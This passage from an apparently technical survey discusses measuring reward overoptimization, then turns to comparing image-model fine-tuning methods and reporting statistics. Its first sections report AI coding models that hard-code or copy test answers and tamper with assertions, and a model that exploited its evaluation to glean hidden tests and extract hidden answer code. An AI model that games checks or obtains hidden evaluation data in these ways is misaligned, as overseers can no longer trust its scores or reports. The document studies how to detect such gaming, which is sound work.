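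*Countdown-Code* (2026) separates the two explanations. Each problem has up to three visible tests, and the rest are hidden. A monitor reads the code of every solution that passes the visible tests and looks for copied test values or hard-coded results. Failing the hidden tests does not by itself count as cheating. After reinforcement learning, the monitor confirmed cheating in 41% of the passing solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the highest rate of any model tested. The rate excludes solutions that fail the visible tests because a model that fails everything would otherwise have a cheating rate of 0%.

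For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 programs pass the visible tests, and 500 of those but no others pass the hidden tests. The reward gap is then 30 percentage points. If the monitor finds hard-coded answers in 120 of the 300 programs that pass only the visible tests, cheating accounts for 12 points of the gap, and ordinary mistakes probably account for most of the other 18.

Hidden tests can prevent cheating from inflating a benchmark score without stopping the cheating. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty contained a hacking pattern, usually memorised sample inputs and outputs. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm. The model's hidden pass rate of 81% was therefore almost entirely genuine, but it did not show that 44% of the failures involved an attempt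 to fake the answer.

Hidden tests share some faults with visible ones. If the same people write both from the same specification, they will probably leave out the same requirements, such as security or readable code. Tests can also be wrong, and *X-Coder* estimates an error rate of about 5% for its training tests. An ambiguous task may have several reasonable solutions, of which the hidden tests accept only one. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, found far more hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, so a gap between visible and hidden test scores on ambiguous problems may reflect both cheating and reasonable differences in interpreting the task.

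### Three scores for the same runs

Hidden tests are useful only if the model can't find out what they contain. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information it wasn't meant to see. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. It counts as cheating any exploit of a bug in the evaluation or any strategy that the task forbids.

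METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depends on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard the run | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | – |

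The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may be too harsh because it assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been informative. The legal study has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its result changes direction when unanswered questions are left out.

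METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concludes from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its rivals. The three figures show that a validity gate, here the cheating check, can change a second score more than most real differences between models would. They are not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is overoptimized, because they are evaluation scores and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether training rewarded anything similar.

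### Classifying transcripts

A developer can also use a language model to judge from the transcript whether the fine-tuned model cheated, instead of scoring the result again. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combined eleven public datasets of such transcripts and tested six language models as classifiers on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The examples include padded essays, hard-coded programs, altered graders and long sessions in which an agent used tools.

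The best classifier, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962, which means it correctly told a hacked transcript from a clean one in 96.2% of such pairs. At a fixed threshold, it classified 93% of transcripts correctly and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean ones.

When cheating is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are hacked. A classifier that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 3.5% of clean transcripts will flag 90 hacked transcripts and about 347 clean ones, so only about one flag in five is correct. A developer can still use the flags to choose which transcripts people should read, but shouldn't report the flagged share as the rate of cheating.

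The classifiers did worse on long sessions with tools, where the risk of undetected cheating is probably greatest. On the two datasets of these sessions, the four strongest of the classifiers tested on every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues note that these datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and labelling, so tool use itself may not be the cause.

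The results also depend on the classifier's input. On a set of 800 examples, removing the model's written reasoning from the transcripts raised the AUROC of a small Qwen classifier from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. Fine-tuning the small classifier on five of the six datasets, with each held out in turn, raised its AUROC on five of the held-out datasets and lowered it by 0.14 on the other. Like a second score, a classifier therefore needs fresh human checks on a new type of transcript.

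Classifying transcripts can catch cheating that a second score misses. If an agent reads the hidden tests and writes a program to pass them, both pass rates will be high, and only the transcript will reveal the cheating. But many failures don't involve a trick that a classifier could detect. If an agent honestly builds ten database features that don't work together, its transcript will contain nothing suspicious, but a hidden test that combines the features will fail. Gradual changes in style are also hard to detect one transcript at a time, as the rubric study found with its simpler monitors.

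The two methods can even give opposite results. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks in which it could hard-code outputs or tamper with the tests' assertions. During ordinary PPO training, its pass rate on held-out tests rose from 31.6% to 37.1%, while the share of solutions that GPT-4 classified as gaming rose from 3.8% to 56.9%. Two other models showed the same pattern.

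These results are compatible because 62.9% of the solutions still failed the held-out tests, and all the gamed solutions could be among them. A model's held-out score doesn't fall if it games only the problems it would have failed anyway. If those gamed solutions passed the visible tests, however, the visible pass rate would have risen much faster than the held-out one, and the widening gap would have revealed the gaming even though the held-out score was improving.

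## How should methods be compared when both scores are reported?

A paper that proposes a fine-tuning method has to show that the method improves on older ones. When every method has a nominal reward and a second score, there are several ways to compare them, and the choice can change which method wins.

### Current practice

Four recent papers on image models show how much practice varies. *VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the final reward from a half-finished image, then uses those predictions for fine-tuning. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes DAV, which alternates between searching for varied, high-scoring images and training the model on them. *NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for a distortion that makes fine-tuned images look too sharp and too high in contrast.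 *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes DFR, which adds a term to each image's reward that depends on the other images the model generates.

The table covers their main image experiments and, for comparison, two papers from 2024. GenEval tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement, and OCR tests whether it shows the requested text. LPIPS and DreamSim are networks that estimate how different two images look. The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of features in two sets of images.

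| Paper | Training reward | Second scores | Diversity | Drift from the pre-trained model | Checkpoints compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, TDPO (2024) | Aesthetic score, PickScore or HPSv2 | ImageReward, HPSv2 or PickScore | By eye | – | Whole curves; sample images at an aesthetic score of about 7 |
| Uehara and colleagues, BRAID (2024) | Learned copy of the aesthetic score | Gated aesthetic score | – | – | Best by the gated score |
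| Dai and colleagues, VARD (2025) | Aesthetic score, PickScore or ImageReward | HPSv2 | – | Fréchet distance | Every 50 steps, as curves |
| Lee and colleagues, DAV (2025) | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore, ImageReward | LPIPS | – | Epoch 100 for DAV and TDPO; last before overoptimization for DDPO and DRaFT |
| Pan and colleagues, NormGuard (2026) | PickScore or HPSv2 | Two multimodal judges, a realism detector | – | Variation in brightness and colour | Iteration 200, with earlier baseline checkpoints in one setting |
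| Passaro and colleagues, DFR (2026) | GenEval or OCR | PickScore, ImageReward (not used to rank) | DreamSim | Fréchet distance | First to reach a set nominal reward |

None of the four recent papers reports a human evaluation of the fine-tuned models' images in its main text. Only DAV and DFR report a diversity score for images. No two of the four use the same rule for choosing checkpoints, and they share so few second scores that a reader can't combine their results. For example, HPSv2 is a second score for VARD but a training reward for NormGuard.

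A second table in the VARD paper tests only for overfitting, not overoptimization, because Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on HPSv2 and then measured HPSv2 on new prompts. They also took the results for the older methods from other papers, where the training conditions may have differed. In their other experiments, they retrained one of those methods, DRaFT, but updated the whole model instead of the small set of added parameters that the original version trains, to isolate the effect of how each method uses gradients. DRaFT's results may therefore differ from those it gives in normal use.

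### Which checkpoints to compare

In this invented example, methods A and B start from the same model, whose nominal reward and second score are both 5.5.

| Step | A: nominal | A: second | A: KL | B: nominal | B: second | B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 12 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 3 |
| 200 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 20 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 300 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 30 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 45 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 12 |

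A has the higher second score after 200 steps, but B does after 400. At a KL divergence of 12, B leads by 6.4 to 6.2. At a nominal reward of 7.0, A leads by 6.5 to 6.4, and those two checkpoints are also each method's best. But B was still improving when training stopped, so a longer run might put it ahead.

Comparing methods after **equal training steps** suits a developer with a fixed budget, but only if a step takes the same amount of computation for every method. TDPO, for example, updates the model far more often per round of sampling than the original DDPO, so Zhang and colleagues also plot the nominal reward against the number of images that the reward model has scored. An epoch of DAV includes a search for good images, so it takes more computation than an epoch of a method without a search. Hours of computation and the number of reward queries are fairer units than steps.

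**Equal KL divergence.** Gao and colleagues advised against using KL divergence to compare different methods, and image models add another difficulty. Stable Diffusion 3.5 turns noise into an image by following a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed of change at each moment. Developers usually penalise the squared difference between the new and old velocities. For samplers that add random noise, a weighted version of this penalty equals the KL divergence between whole generation paths, which can only overstate the divergence between the finished images:

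$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\text{images}).$$

Two models that produce the same images by different paths still have a positive path divergence. Uehara and colleagues use the same penalty strength for BRAID and standard fine-tuning, but this doesn't equalise the divergence because the two methods maximise different rewards.

Comparing methods at the same nominal reward shows how much damage each one does in reaching it. Passaro and colleagues compare DFR with RAM, the method it builds on, at several strengths of RAM's KL penalty. When the OCR reward first reached 0.96, RAM with a penalty strength of 2 had a Fréchet distance of 219 from the pre-trained model on the test prompts, compared with 137 at a strength of 5. The stronger penalty took about twice as long to reach that reward.

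The comparison also depends on the threshold. At a GenEval reward of 0.95, the version of DFR based on maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between two sets of samples) was 9% more diverse than the most diverse RAM setting. At 0.96 its lead was 13%, but mainly because that RAM setting no longer qualified. A setting qualifies only if all three of its training runs reach the threshold, so one unlucky run can exclude it. On OCR, RAM qualified at strengths of 2, 4 and 5 but not 3. Another method's reward jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between two checkpoints, so Passaro and colleagues had to evaluate it at 0.94 instead of 0.95.

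Comparing each method at its best checkpoint makes sense for someone who wants to use the resulting model, provided that the score used to choose the checkpoint is reliable and every method gets the same treatment. Lee and colleagues instead evaluated DAV at a fixed epoch and two older methods at the last checkpoint before overoptimization. Stopping the older methods early protects their second scores but limits their nominal rewards. The gap between DAV's aesthetic score of 8.04 and DRaFT's 7.22 therefore depends partly on where Lee and colleagues decided that DRaFT's overoptimization began.

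Pan and colleagues tested whether stopping the baseline's training earlier would do as well as NormGuard. In one setting, the baseline's realism score fell from 0.259 at iteration 160 to 0.240 at iteration 200, while its PickScore rose from 0.898 to 0.905. At iteration 200, NormGuard scored 0.274 for realism and 0.910 on PickScore, higher than every tested baseline checkpoint on both. A baseline checkpoint earlier than those tested might have matched NormGuard's realism, though probably with a lower PickScore.

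The separate test of KL penalties may have compared checkpoints from different iterations. The PickScore and realism figures for the model with neither penalty are identical to the baseline's at iteration 160, while the NormGuard figures are those from iteration 200. If the no-penalty figures do come from iteration 160, NormGuard had 40 more iterations of training.

Zhang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues plot both scores over the whole run, which lets readers apply whichever rule they need. The developer should still choose one main rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, in the example above, method A's developer could report the comparison at step 200 and method B's developer the one at step 400, and both results would be true but misleading.

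### Choosing and reporting with the same score

A score not used in training can still influence the result if the developer uses it to choose the model. In BRAID's image comparison, Uehara and colleagues pick each method's best checkpoint by the gated aesthetic score and then report that score. Their DNA and RNA experiments allow 120 × 20 online evaluations to tune settings such as penalty strength and the number of epochs. These evaluations use the same held-out reward model as the final results.

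This is defensible. Every method gets the same budget, so none loses merely because of poor default settings. Uehara and colleagues also follow common practice in offline reinforcement learning, where the training data are fixed in advance. A laboratory might well be able to test a few designs before choosing a model, even if it couldn't afford to test them throughout training.

The reported score tends to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy scores, as in best-of-$n$. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a genuine reward of 6.0. The developer scores only a sample of each checkpoint's outputs, which gives each average score a random error with standard deviation 0.05. The scorer also overrates some checkpoints and underrates others, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The combined standard deviation is about 0.11, and the largest of 20 normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations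 above the mean, so the highest score is about 6.21 on average.

If the developer generates new outputs from the winning checkpoint and scores them with the same scorer, the average drops only to about 6.17. New outputs remove the sampling error, but the scorer still overrates the checkpoint. A different scorer with independent errors would give 6.00 on average.

Giving two methods an equal budget doesn't guarantee that their scores are inflated equally. If the errors in checkpoint scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 for one method and 0.15 for the other, choosing the best of 20 checkpoints adds about 0.09 to the first method's score and 0.28 to the second's. The second method would appear to win by about 0.19 even if both were equally good.

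In the BRAID checkpoint comparison, the best checkpoint's lead was too large for sampling error to explain easily, so the scorer's errors are the greater concern.

The remedy is to use a different score for each of training, choosing checkpoints and settings, and reporting the final result. The developer should also use different prompts for choosing and reporting, and not go back to tuning after seeing the final score. Passaro and colleagues apply a similar principle to their diversity and drift measures. They don't count a comparison if DFR's training reward used the same image encoder as the measure, or a closely related one.

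Three scorers are not always available. Splitting a set of laboratory measurements three ways leaves less data for each scorer and makes all three less accurate. A developer with only two scorers can use the second to choose the checkpoint and have people judge the final outputs. People then need to judge only the chosen models, not every candidate. If even that is too expensive, the developer can use the second scorer for both jobs and report having done so. Using a separate set of outputs for each job at least removes the sampling error.

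### The reward gap is not a ranking

A small reward gap might seem to identify the best method. But in the DNA-binding experiment, guidance had the smallest gap and tied for the lowest genuine reward. The reason is simple arithmetic:

$$\text{second score} = \text{nominal reward} - \text{reward gap}.$$

A low nominal reward can outweigh a small gap. The pre-trained model often has a gap near zero, so ranking methods by the gap can favour one that does nothing.

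Dividing the gain in genuine reward by the gain in nominal reward can still rank guidance above ELEGANT, although ELEGANT's sequences bind better. If the pre-trained model's genuine reward was 0.45, the same as its nominal reward, the ratio is 86% for guidance and 80% for ELEGANT.

The gap between the two scores reliably ranks methods by second score only when they all have the same nominal reward, and in that case the second score alone is enough. The gap is more useful for tracking whether one method's two scores diverge over time, but this also requires both scores to be on the same scale. In the NormGuard experiments, PickScore values are around 0.87 and HPSv2 values around 0.31, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

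### What averages hide

Two models can have the same average second score while their outputs differ in ways that matter to users. As in the gated-score example, one average can combine excellent images with complete failures, so the share of invalid outputs needs its own column.

The spread of scores matters even when every output is valid. Suppose one model's images always score 6.5, while half of another model's images score 5 and half score 8, so both models average 6.5. A user who generates four images and keeps the best gets an average of about 7.8 from the second model but 6.5 from the first. A user who generates only one image may prefer the first model for its consistency. Uehara and colleagues plot the distribution of scores for each method, which shows such differences. A developer can also report the average of the lowest tenth of scores and the share of prompts on which fine-tuning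 made the model worse.

Scores for single outputs also can't reveal a loss of diversity, so the developer needs a measure that compares outputs with one another. DreamSim diversity does this by turning each image into a list of numbers $z(x)$ of length 1 and averaging the dissimilarity of all pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-z(x)^{\top}z(x')\right] = 1-\left\lVert\mathbb{E}[z(x)]\right\rVert^2.$$

If every image is identical, the average of $z(x)$ also has length 1 and the diversity is 0. If the vectors $z(x)$ point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, so the diversity is higher.

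Passaro and colleagues measured diversity over 64 images per prompt. The pre-trained model scored 0.302 on the GenEval test prompts. At a GenEval reward of 0.95, the most diverse RAM setting scored 0.184, a 39% loss, and the most diverse version of DFR scored 0.218, a 28% loss. The training reward for this DFR version included DreamSim diversity. The researchers measured final diversity with a part of the DreamSim network that training had not used, but the two parts may share some errors.

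Looking at a few pictures is a poor substitute for a diversity score. Zhang and colleagues found TDPO's sample images more varied than DDPO's at the same aesthetic score, but when Lee and colleagues measured LPIPS diversity, TDPO scored lower than DDPO (0.39 against 0.48). The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Lee and colleagues used a different version of Stable Diffusion and didn't match the aesthetic scores. The gap between the LPIPS scores is also only about 1.4 standard errors.

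Diversity within a prompt differs from diversity across prompts. A model that always produces the same picture for "dog" and another for "cat" has some diversity across prompts but none within them. Lee and colleagues plot both, though their main table gives only the average over all images. A diversity score is informative only alongside validity and a second score, because neither kind of diversity measures quality. Random noise, for example, is highly diverse.

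A model has to drift from its starting point to improve, and Passaro and colleagues note that staying close also preserves the pre-trained model's biases. Estimates from small samples overstate drift. Two sets of 64 images from the same model would have a Fréchet distance well above zero, so the developer should measure that distance and report it as a reference.

### A reporting template

The template below uses invented numbers for an image model. The first part describes how the developer made the comparison.

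| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Genuine reward | People's ratings of attractiveness and match to the prompt |
| Training score | Aesthetic predictor |
| Selection score | ImageReward, on 100 prompts |
| Reporting score | Human ratings from 1 to 10, on 200 other prompts |
| Training runs | 5 per method, with the same 5 seeds |
| Budget per run | 50,000 reward queries, 20 checkpoints |
| Main comparison | Each run's best checkpoint by the selection score |
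| Additional comparison | First checkpoint with a nominal reward of 7.0 |

The second part gives the results. Except where the row names the additional comparison, the figures come from the checkpoints in the main comparison.

| Measure | Pre-trained | Method A | Method B | A minus B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal reward | 5.5 | 7.2 | 7.6 | −0.4 (−0.6 to −0.2) |
| Human rating | 5.6 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55) |
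| Human rating at nominal reward 7.0 | – | 6.4 | 6.3 | 0.10 (−0.15 to 0.35) |
| Invalid images | 1% | 3% | 8% | −5 points (−9 to −1) |
| Mean of lowest tenth of ratings | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 (0.5 to 2.1) |
| Diversity within prompts | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |
| Fréchet distance | 40 (two samples) | 110 | 125 | −15 (−27 to −3) |

A developer choosing between these models should choose A, which has better ratings and fewer failures even though its nominal reward is lower. The evidence that A does less damage at a given nominal reward is weaker, because the interval in the third row includes zero. Both methods lost a good deal of diversity, which does not show up in the nominal reward or the human ratings.

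The intervals use paired differences. People rate images from both methods for the same prompts, so a prompt that is hard for both has little effect on the difference. The developer also has to account for variation between training runs, since another seed might have produced a better or worse model. Let $S$ be the number of seeds and $P$ the number of prompts. For each seed, average the difference over all prompts, and call the standard deviation of these $S$ averages $s_{\text{seed}}$. Averaging over seeds for each prompt gives $s_{\text{prompt}}$ in the same way. A slightly cautious standard error is then

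$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{s_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P}}.$$

For the human ratings, take $s_{\text{seed}} = 0.2$ and $s_{\text{prompt}} = 0.9$. With 5 seeds and 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.11. A $t$ distribution with about 9 degrees of freedom, which allows for the small number of seeds, gives a 95% interval of 0.30 ± 0.25. An interval based on prompts alone would be 0.30 ± 0.13, which is too narrow because it ignores variation between training runs. More prompts or images can't fix this, because they don't reduce the first term.

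With only three seeds, the interval would be 0.30 ± 0.39 and the result would be inconclusive. Lee, Pan, Passaro and their colleagues usually use three seeds in their image experiments. Lee and colleagues report average ImageReward scores of 0.95 for DAV and 0.27 for DDPO, but DDPO's three runs had a standard deviation of 1.01, so the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors. DAV's lead over DRaFT in aesthetic score is much clearer, at about 6 standard errors. Passaro and colleagues count a difference as a win if it exceeds the larger of the two methods' standard deviations. With three seeds, such a difference can be as small as 1.2 standard errors, so a single win is weak evidence. DFR's wins are more convincing because they recur across tasks and measures.
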